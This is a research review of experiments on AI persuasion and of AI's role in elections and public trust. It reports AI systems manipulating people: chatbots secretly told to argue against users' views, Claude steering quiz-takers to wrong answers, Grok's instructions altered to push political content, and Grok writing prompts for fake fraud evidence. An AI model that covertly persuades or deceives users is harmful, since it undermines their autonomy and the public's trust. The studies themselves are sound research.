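Three of the experiments measured opinions on British policy issues. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people, the 87 best performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. In every group except the ordinary people, the best persuader could win £1,000.

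| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's own effect was about 12.9 points. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% in the groups with human persuaders. No individual human persuader did reliably better than AI.

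The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up by giving 43 of them eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. Comparing AI with the debaters within each experiment, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

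When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, most of the effect had worn off. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A lasting shift of about two points from one chat is small but still notable.

### Why AI beat the experts

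The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To remove this advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI limited to human message length and typing speed. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Without these limits, the AI led by 4.1 points.

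People talked to the AI for about the same number of turns with or without the limits, but the slower version made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The limits also lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by far more than their ratings of its warmth. This suggests that AI was more persuasive because it delivered more information, rather than because it found some weakness in human psychology.

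The test changed the length and speed of the messages together, so it cannot show which mattered more. More claims may provide more evidence, be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular person, or just make the case seem strong. Fast replies may also have left people less time to think of objections. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, as a real campaigner might, so AI's lead may be smaller in practice.

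Other evidence also suggests that information matters. PsyPost reports that when researchers led by Lin stopped chatbots from using facts and evidence, the chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power. But Chen and colleagues, whose March 2026 comparison covered seven models released in 2025, point out that this restriction might make a model worse at conversation in general.

Their own results fit the volume explanation less well. They measured the share of people who came to support or oppose a higher minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, not the average shift on a 100-point scale. In their second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted this share by an average of 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Instructions to use facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to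 11.0.

Conversations that relied more on sources and numbers did not change opinions more than others did. Conversations that urged people to act, such as by calling a state representative, changed opinions more, but this was a correlation and may mean only that the AI suggested action to people who were already changing their minds. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent evidence was in a conversation instead of counting claims, so they did not directly test whether making more claims is more persuasive. They did show that telling a model to use more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive. The number of claims AI makes is the best available explanation of why it beat the debaters, but it may not explain why one model is more persuasive than another.

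*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that confident language helped AI persuade people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid humans tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. Claude did better, and its use of words such as "completely" and "totally" partly accounted for its lead. In the experiments with debaters, however, AI used fewer such words than the humans and still won, so confident language may have helped an older model with quiz questions but does not explain the later results.

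### Opinions and actions

Someone who moves from 40 to 53 on a scale of support may never act on it. In the fourth experiment with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The experts were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21. About four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor AI had a detectable effect on a new donation.

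Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers were paying participants to talk to the AI, but a signature is still much better evidence of influence than a change on a rating scale.

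The versions of AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two effects across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in their first experiment, or across the eight strategies in their second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that could draw on every technique raised it by 23.7 points.

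The study made few comparisons, and every strategy worked fairly well on signatures, so there was little variation in which to detect a correlation. It therefore doesn't show that opinions are irrelevant to action, but it does mean we can't assume that an AI twice as good at changing minds would be twice as good at getting people to act. AI changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause, but mostly got signatures from people who did. A political campaign could therefore find AI more useful for rousing supporters than for converting opponents.

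The evidence that AI persuades people by saying more than humans do therefore covers opinions but not actions. AI also beat the canvassers at fundraising, but that experiment did not include a version limited to human speed, so we don't know whether a slower AI would still have done better.

### Whether reading speed sets a ceiling

If AI changes opinions by supplying more information, it will eventually supply more than people can read. A rough calculation suggests it is already getting close to that limit. In the experiments with debaters, AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. An adult reading at a typical 240 words a minute would need eight minutes to read that, and the conversations usually lasted 14. Three times as many words would take 24 minutes to read, which is longer than the whole conversation even without the time needed to write replies.

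The gains also appear to shrink as claims accumulate. Going from 12 claims to 37, roughly a tripling, added about 4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each further tripling should add about the same amount. Gaining another 4 points would take about 110 claims in total, and 4 more would take about 340. Few people would sit through that many claims, let alone absorb them.

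AI could also fit more claims into the same number of words. The version limited to human length made about one claim every 29 words, compared with one every 52 for the unlimited version. At the higher density, the unlimited version could make about 65 claims at its current length, which would add around 2 points on the same curve. That leaves some room for improvement, but much less than the word "superhuman" implies.

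A chatbot can also make its case over several days, which gets around the limit on what people will read in one sitting but requires them to keep coming back. Hackenburg and colleagues think the need to hold people's attention may be the most important constraint on AI persuasion. They also cite communication theories that posit hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, which would apply even to people who kept reading.

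### What could raise the ceiling

These calculations assume that AI will keep persuading in the same way, but better training could change that. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute expects further gains from larger models, and perhaps even more from improvements in the later stages of training. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), researchers rewarded small models for changing another AI's views, and the models became better at persuading AIs they had not trained against. The trained models were still less persuasive than leading ones, and success with AI listeners may not carry over to people.

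Nobody has published a full-scale attempt to train a model to persuade human listeners. The judge in the levers study was trained on about 56,000 conversations, while Barnes imagined a developer paying for 30 million. The judge also only chose between replies that an existing model had written, so that model could not learn new ways to persuade from it. The gain of 0.6 points on commercial models is therefore weak evidence that training has reached its limit. Hackenburg and colleagues finished all their experiments on opinions by May 2026, so those experiments don't cover any model released since.

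Voice and video could add warmth and presence. But if AI leads because it says more, speech should narrow the gap. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at around 150, and a spoken AI could not go much faster and still be understood. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite studies in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than text. A spoken contest with the same debaters would be a good test. If the amount said explains AI's lead, they should do much better than they did by typing.

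Long relationships are harder to judge. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had about 2,000 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People who talked to versions that joked, shared invented experiences and tried to build a bond became more attached to the AI, and somewhat more reliant on it, than those who talked to a colder version. This happened even though the friendly versions lost most of their lead in how engaging people found them. A companion bot would need this sort of bond to influence its users, but the results concern attachment and do not show that the AI could change anyone's politics.

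Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, followed 770 Italians through four weekly conversations about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. People mostly kept their initial convictions, although those who trusted AI more were more likely to report a change of mind. This was a weak test of AI persuasion, because the website encouraged participants to look for mistakes in the AI's arguments. In the field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, eight weeks of covert persuasion barely moved people's views, which also gives little sign that small effects build up. Still, four or eight weeks is short compared with the years someone might spend with a trusted assistant.

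The clearest sign of a new kind of ability would be an AI that clearly beat the best human persuaders even when limited to human length and speed. Volume could not explain that result, so the AI would have to be choosing better arguments, reading people better or exploiting something that humans cannot. Volume alone would also struggle to explain an effect that grew over repeated conversations instead of fading between them. So far, the slowed-down AI has only tied with some of the best debaters in the world, which is impressive but within the human range.

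### The distance to Barnes's top level

The finding that 48% of opponents changed sides after talking to AI does not show that AI has reached Barnes's top level, at which about half of users trust an AI above other sources for days, even though they know it may lie. These people changed sides on a single policy and had not been warned that the AI might lie. Up to a third of opponents also changed sides after talking to a human.

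Liu and colleagues came closer to Barnes's conditions in their quiz, because they told participants that their partner might be an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people's accuracy was 55%, compared with 70% for those who took the quiz alone. That is serious deception, though most answers were still right. Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank by about a point with each question. After participants confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they followed its advice 60% of the time, down from 73%. There was no such drop with human persuaders.

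At Barnes's top level, people would still trust the AI after seeing evidence of this kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and people might find it harder to catch a newer one making false claims. In the experiments with debaters, whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. An AI may therefore be able to keep people's trust as long as they don't notice its errors, and errors are harder to notice on policy questions than in a factual quiz.

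## Whether AI persuasion reaches people in ordinary life and moves elections

In May 2025 a baseball podcast's account on the social network X asked Grok, the site's chatbot, run by Elon Musk's company xAI, for a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that Grok answered the question and then added a long passage about attacks on white farmers in South Africa. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reports that it did the same to someone who had asked how many times the television company HBO had changed its name. The off-topic replies stopped after a few hours. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

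PolitiFact recounts that in February 2025 users also discovered that someone had manipulated Grok's answers so that it would not name Musk as a spreader of misinformation. In July, Grok praised Hitler. Users noticed all three episodes because they were blatant, and a subtler change might never have been noticed. A company could influence millions of people without their knowledge by telling its assistant to favour one side of an argument whenever it could do so naturally.

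The experiments in which AI out-argued canvassers and champion debaters can't show whether AI persuasion would work in ordinary life, because the researchers paid people to discuss a political question. Most people who open a chatbot want help with something else.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested AI persuasion under more ordinary conditions by building their own chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, like the commercial products. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 3,160 people took part in the main experiment. Participants first used the platform for about four weeks so that they would come to know and trust it. Those who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences.

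For the next eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026, some participants used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

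The researchers picked basic income because persuasion had a good chance of working on that topic. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it can come up in a chat about jobs, bills or automation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). On whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, that was about 1 percentage point, and the margin of error easily included zero. One open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD, or 21 points.

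After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across the subject through the chatbot, so the researchers put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and added suggested questions about money to the home page. By the end, 60% had come across the subject at least once. It came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

People in the covert group rated the platform about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for bias and for intent to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers. The loss might be small, since the covert group trusted the platform as much as the others did and sent about as many messages.

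### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Among people who finished the final survey, those in the covert group were 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the AI argued its assigned side. This is less than 60% because the AI sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing that side. If the whole effect came from those conversations, the people they reached moved by about 0.068 SD, since 0.51 × 0.068 is roughly 0.034.

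If the argument had reached every user, the average effect would still have been only about 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of what an open conversation achieved. The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign. Missed exposure explains a factor of two, and the weakness of the arguments that did reach users explains a factor of five, so the scarcity of openings is the smaller part of the explanation.

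| What the researchers compared | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| One open conversation, measured straight afterwards | 0.36 |
| Covert persuasion, per person reached, among people with an opening for the subject in the last day | 0.14 |
| Covert persuasion, per person reached | 0.068 |
| Covert persuasion, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |

Forgetting probably explains some of the weakness. People who had the open conversation answered the survey immediately afterwards, whereas someone in the covert group might have met the argument weeks earlier. The effect per person reached was twice as large where a natural opening had arisen within the past day. However, the researchers did not choose these people at random, and those who had just been discussing money or work may differ from the rest. They also dropped a planned follow-up survey, so we don't know how much of the open conversation's effect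 would have lasted.

The covert arguments were also short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. This fits the earlier evidence that AI changes opinions by supplying a lot of information. Having more of these conversations did not make up for their brevity. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

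The chatbot's secrecy did not prevent it from persuading people. In a pilot, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly argued to some of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The covert argument moved opinion by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained after three weeks, but by nine weeks the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A hidden agenda can thus work reasonably well once people are discussing the subject, so how much covert persuasion matters depends on how often people bring up politics themselves.

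### How far the result carries

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla give reasons to think real covert persuasion would do even worse. They chose an issue on which opinions should move easily, whereas most people already know which party they prefer. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and changed the platform halfway through to create more openings to persuade them. Conversations about abortion, immigration and the war in Iran were all much rarer than those about economic problems.

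The experiment may also understate what a determined company could do. The researchers deliberately kept their instructions to the model restrained, and they did not train the model itself to be more persuasive, as a company could. Participants had used the platform for only a month before the persuasion began, and they knew they were in a study that might show them persuasive material.

The result is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change many people's politics by having its chatbot slip in remarks. It is much weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot for political advice. A company could also slant its chatbot's answers slightly on hundreds of topics, and the effects might add up to a general lean to the left or right. The researchers reply that slanting so many answers would give outside auditors more chances to catch it.

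### How often voters ask AI about politics

In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, according to Anthropic figures cited in the field experiment's paper. Users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01% of conversations, or some 25 in a sample of 250,000. The broader category of politics, public policy and social issues accounted for 5.75%.

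Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analysed Anthropic's data for April and May. Politics ranked 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. People mostly wanted an explanation, and only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, politics' share of conversations rose by about a fifth relative to states that voted later, so people turn to AI more about politics when they have a vote to cast.

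Political use of AI can seem rarer than it is when measured as a share of conversations. In the field experiment, only 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms, but that was 1,501 conversations among 3,160 people, or nearly one for every two participants in eight weeks. The researchers paid participants to chat, and a few people may have had many of these conversations. Still, a single answer about the ballot can matter, even to someone who mostly asks an AI about other things.

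Claude's users may not be typical either. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5% and 18% of queries in datasets from Grok and ChatGPT were political, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). These users may also be unusual, because Grok's users are on a social network full of political argument and the ChatGPT users had donated their conversations to researchers. The datasets also define "political" differently, which could account for much of the difference.

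About half of American adults use chatbots, and a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). But a later Pew survey that Bode and Groome cite found that only 8% had used one for information about the 2026 election. A higher share had planned to in May, when a poll of registered voters in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15% intended to seek political information from chatbots.

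AI reaches many more people through search engines. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which about two in five voters had received election details from an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source of election information. Figures on chatbot use leave out the voters who saw these summaries, because they had not chosen to consult a chatbot. But a summary of a few lines is closer to the covert group's brief remarks than to a nine-minute argument, and it probably persuades about as little as those remarks did, unless the reader had no view to begin with.

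People often have no view in local elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral election. Taylor asked Claude for strategic options, and it recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over city council member Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman advanced, and Pratt did not. Few people ask for this kind of advice, but those who do are open to persuasion and have a vote to cast. A biased assistant could do more damage in a council race with no news coverage than in a Senate race.

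### What voters get when they ask

The Brennan Center for Justice tested six of the most popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, between February and August 2026. Its researchers posed as people who believed American elections were rigged, borrowing details from real election deniers' social media feeds, and put false claims to the chatbots. All six rejected every conspiracy theory, even when pressed.

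Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, had expected the opposite, because chatbots tend to flatter and agree with their users. Norden says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that the chatbots often praised the questioner's patriotism and then presented evidence against the claim, which may be more convincing than a blunt correction. If so, AI's everyday influence on beliefs about election fraud could be good.

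The details were less reliable. A third of the answers contained a factual error, and half contained either an inaccuracy or a bad citation. In one example from Ahmed, Claude correctly explained why one bribed election worker could not rig a result, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Bode and Groome report that in another test, Kevin Greene of Princeton found that answers about when, where and how to vote were right about 92% to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained an error. These results may not conflict, because the date of an election is easier to get right than a contested political question.

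The Brennan Center's researchers also asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for generating fake evidence of fraud. Most refused, but Grok wrote them. Every image, video or audio tool the researchers then tried made some convincing fakes. When asked whether the fakes were real, chatbots were usually wrong, even about images they had made themselves, and some credited the pictures to real photographers.

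When the researchers repeated the image tests in October, ChatGPT had improved and produced only cartoons. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. These tests are useful to the companies, but they measure what the tools will do for someone who sets out to deceive, not how many voters saw such an image or whether they believed it.

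### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the case most often cited as proof that online manipulation can decide a national vote. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round on 24 November with about 23%. He had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

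Intelligence documents declassified by the president mainly described a coordinated network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, hidden payments to influencers who promoted Georgescu, and TikTok's failure to label political content. The court's ruling referred to undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign, but the published documents did not show that chatbots or deepfakes had persuaded anyone. TikTok's recommendation algorithm is a form of AI and clearly helped Georgescu reach people, but this is evidence about the platforms of the past decade rather than about generative AI.

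It is also unclear who was responsible for the campaign and how many votes it won. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a governing party, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul an election based on classified intelligence alone.

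The authorities barred Georgescu from standing in the rerun. In May 2025 another nationalist, George Simion, won about 41% in the first round before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Many Romanians evidently wanted a nationalist candidate, and TikTok may have determined which one they noticed in 2024. If so, it had a large effect on the result without changing anyone's political views much.

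### The 2026 midterms

The American midterms were the first national elections in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 such advertisements by May. Its September release, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), counted at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them. By the October count, little more than a month later, known spending had reached $137 million, compared with about $50,000 over the whole 2024 cycle.

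The researchers found the advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for tell-tale images, so they missed some. Disclaimers were often absent, partly because disclosure laws vary from state to state (Franz and Ridout, 2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*). Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had none. One unlabelled advertisement showed New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, walking with New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and reminding him not to say "affordable", though neither the walk nor the remark happened (Walker, 2026, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads*).

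The spending shows that campaigns put AI-made material in front of voters. After studying the deepfakes of 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan stressed how hard it is to get anyone to watch a fake, but a campaign largely avoids that problem when it buys airtime. The total is still a poor measure of AI's influence. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) makes clear that it includes advertisements that used AI only in part. Campaigns would also presumably have spent much of the money on ordinary advertisements otherwise. AI's contribution is the difference between the effect of an AI-made attack ad and the effect of the ad it replaced, and that difference might be close to zero.

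Advertisements also aren't interactive, and the largest effects in experiments came from conversations. Campaigns have begun to use chatbots to talk with voters too. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that the chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. They can only reach voters who are willing to talk to them, who may mostly be supporters already.

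Other political groups have tried to influence the chatbots that voters already use. Xinhua describes CampSight, a platform from the left-wing group Run for Something that tracks AI models' answers about candidates and suggests how to change them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic. This approach needs no cooperation from the AI company, and the field experiment did not test it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla think biased sources could have larger effects than those they found.

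By early December nobody appeared to have published a study that isolates AI's effect on votes in the midterms. The field experiment came out three weeks after the election, but it ended in September and concerned basic income. Bode and Groome's article also appeared afterwards, though the researchers it describes had met days before the vote. In Tadepalli's comparison of results with polls, the party that did most of the AI advertising fell short in key races. This is useful evidence against a very large effect, but not that the advertisements backfired, because campaigns may spend most on attacks in the races they most fear losing.

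### Tracing a vote back to AI

AI persuasion could decide a close election and still have too small an effect to detect in the result. Suppose a company with a third of all chatbot users secretly made its chatbot favour one candidate. About half of adults use chatbots, so it would reach about a sixth of adults. If it moved those people by 1 point, as in the covert experiment, the candidate's share of the vote would rise by about 0.17 points and the margin by about 0.33. This estimate assumes that chatbot users vote at the same rate as everyone else, and it is probably too high, since people hold firmer views about candidates than about basic income. A shift of this size would change the winner only in an extremely close race, and it is far smaller than the usual error in polls.

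Even a good experiment can miss an effect this small. The estimate of 1 point had a standard error (a measure of how far chance might throw it off) of 1.36 points. Reducing that to 0.5, so that a 1-point estimate could be distinguished from chance, would take about seven times as many people, or roughly 19,000. They would also have to use the chatbot for weeks, which is expensive.

Open persuasion could have a much larger effect if people sought it out. If all of the 8% who used chatbots for election information had a conversation as persuasive as the open one about basic income, the result would shift by about 1.7 points. That is close to a worst case for open persuasion at present levels of use, since most of these people wanted facts and the chatbots were not trying to persuade them. The shift would grow in proportion as more people turned to AI.

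In a very close race, it may not make sense to say that AI decided the result. If a candidate wins by 500 votes, a deepfake that swayed 600 people made the difference, but so did a rainstorm that kept 600 people at home and a television debate that swayed a thousand. Reporters will naturally single out the deepfake because it is new.

Election results also show only the net effect of competing campaigns, which can hide the effect of AI. If both parties use AI equally well, their efforts may cancel out, and AI will seem to have made no difference even though either party would have lost votes by giving it up. If one side uses AI far more, as the Republicans did in 2026, its opponents can respond with ordinary advertisements, corrections or complaints about the deepfakes.

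Effects also fade, as they did in the social media pilot, so a conversation in August is likely to have much less effect in November than in a survey taken straight afterwards. This gives campaigns a reason to save their best persuasion for the last few days, when rivals are also spending heavily, the news is full of politics, and any one influence is hardest to separate from the others.

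## Whether damage to public trust builds up or is repaired

People could forget every individual fake and still trust their courts, newspapers and election officials less. Suppose a wave of AI-made videos circulates before an election and trust in the news falls by ten points. Trust might return to its old level once the videos stop, or it might settle at a lower one. A third possibility is that the country loses some of its ability to recover, because newspapers have closed or nobody believes their corrections, and the next wave does more damage.

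In the resilience model described earlier, only this last outcome leads to collapse, and a fall in trust alone cannot show that it is happening. A fall in trust also isn't always harmful. People lose something useful when they stop believing a usually accurate newspaper, but they may be better off if they stop believing videos from strangers on TikTok.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend in 2019, but politicians were already trying to benefit from dismissing real evidence as fake. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur a failed coup.

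*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes both cases and tests whether the tactic works. It reports five survey experiments with 15,287 Americans, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real story about one of four politicians who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Two were from each party, and none was still in office. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. The researchers told participants afterwards that they had made up the statements.

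Both versions raised support for the politician when the story was written, by 0.17 SD for stressing uncertainty and 0.21 SD for blaming opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% for one who called the story fake. Even supporters of the other party softened a little. Against video, however, only one of four tests showed a gain. In that test, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 SD.

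This dividend may depend little on AI. In another of the experiments, a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation worked almost as well as calling the story fake, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. A fact-check could also eliminate the gain.

The reassuring result for video may be out of date, since far more people now know what AI can do. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 3.0 among those who read the apology. Those who read the false claim were also more inclined to think the clip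 had been manipulated.

That is a large gap, but comparing the lie with an apology makes it look more effective than it was. An apology confirms the scandal, so part of the gap probably reflects the damage done by confessing. Schiff and colleagues had instead compared their video claims with silence. Only about a sixth of the gap was linked to viewers' belief that the clip was fake. The participants also knew little about the politicians, whereas voters often have years of other evidence about their own.

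With one exception, neither group of researchers found that falsely calling a story fake directly reduced trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues found trust 0.12 SD lower after such a claim than after an apology, possibly because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. Only 23% to 33% of their comparison groups trusted the media, so trust had limited room to fall. They tested a single lie, so their results don't show what happens when politicians call true stories fake every week for years.

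### Doubt that spreads to true news

Warnings about AI can also make people doubt accurate reports. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a false story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. All participants then judged eight news items, four genuine and four AI-made. Those who had seen the video called roughly 4 percentage points more of the items fake, including true ones as well as false ones, and were no better at telling them apart. Most said the video had frightened them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore".

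Half of the items in the experiment were false, a much higher share than most people see in their news. If 5 items in 100 were false, calling an extra 4% of both true and false items fake would catch 0.2 more false items and reject 3.8 more true ones. General suspicion is therefore a poor defence unless falsehoods are common or suspicion leads people to check.

People can also reject a fake for reasons that would lead them to reject a genuine recording. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on an AI-generated recording that circulated in Sudan during its civil war. Distrust of the source appeared in 37% of comments, and only 10.3% mentioned the use of AI. Many commenters dismissed the recording because it conflicted with their politics. They were right, but they would probably have dismissed an authentic recording from the same account too.

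A much larger experiment suggests that doubt can also lead people back to reliable sources. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two short quizzes. Readers who had to pick out AI-generated images got only 28% of the answers right, while those who had to say where real photographs had been taken got 88% right.

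The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 SD. It also lowered trust in every outlet and platform on the list, including Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, though by an average of only 0.05 SD in these results, or 0.1 SD in Campante and colleagues' 2025 version. Yet readers who took the quiz visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often over the next three days, and about a third fewer had cancelled their subscriptions after five months.

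Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can limit the damage to its own reporting. The newspaper then becomes more valuable relative to other sources, so readers can need it more even if they trust it a little less. This is a plausible form of repair, but 94% of the quiz-takers already subscribed, and the extra visits came from heavy readers. Light readers did not change their habits, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that people who had given up on newspapers would return to them.

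### How quickly the damage fades

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Michael Hameleers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam, who followed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands for about a week. Some participants watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, or of the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants. Most doubted the videos, but their opinion of the politician still fell, especially if they had been supporters.

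This supports Cailin O'Connor's point about the Talarico advertisement, that the emotional effect of a fake can outlast belief in it. But the effect didn't last much longer than the belief, because most of the damage had gone by the end of the week. Time did more than correction in this case. Fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the videos but didn't repair the politicians' reputations, and general warnings about false news did almost nothing.

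Damage that fades can still add up if new fakes keep appearing. Suppose each fake lowers a politician's rating by 4 points, and half of the total loss is recovered each week. The effect of a single fake would be almost gone after a month. With a new fake every week, the rating would soon move between 4 and 8 points below its original level. If only a quarter of the loss were recovered each week, it would end up between 12 and 16 points down. In both cases the damage would last as long as the fakes continued, but the rating would recover once they stopped. Seeing the Pelosi deepfake twice did deepen the damage, but two viewings in a week are far less exposure than a permanent campaign.

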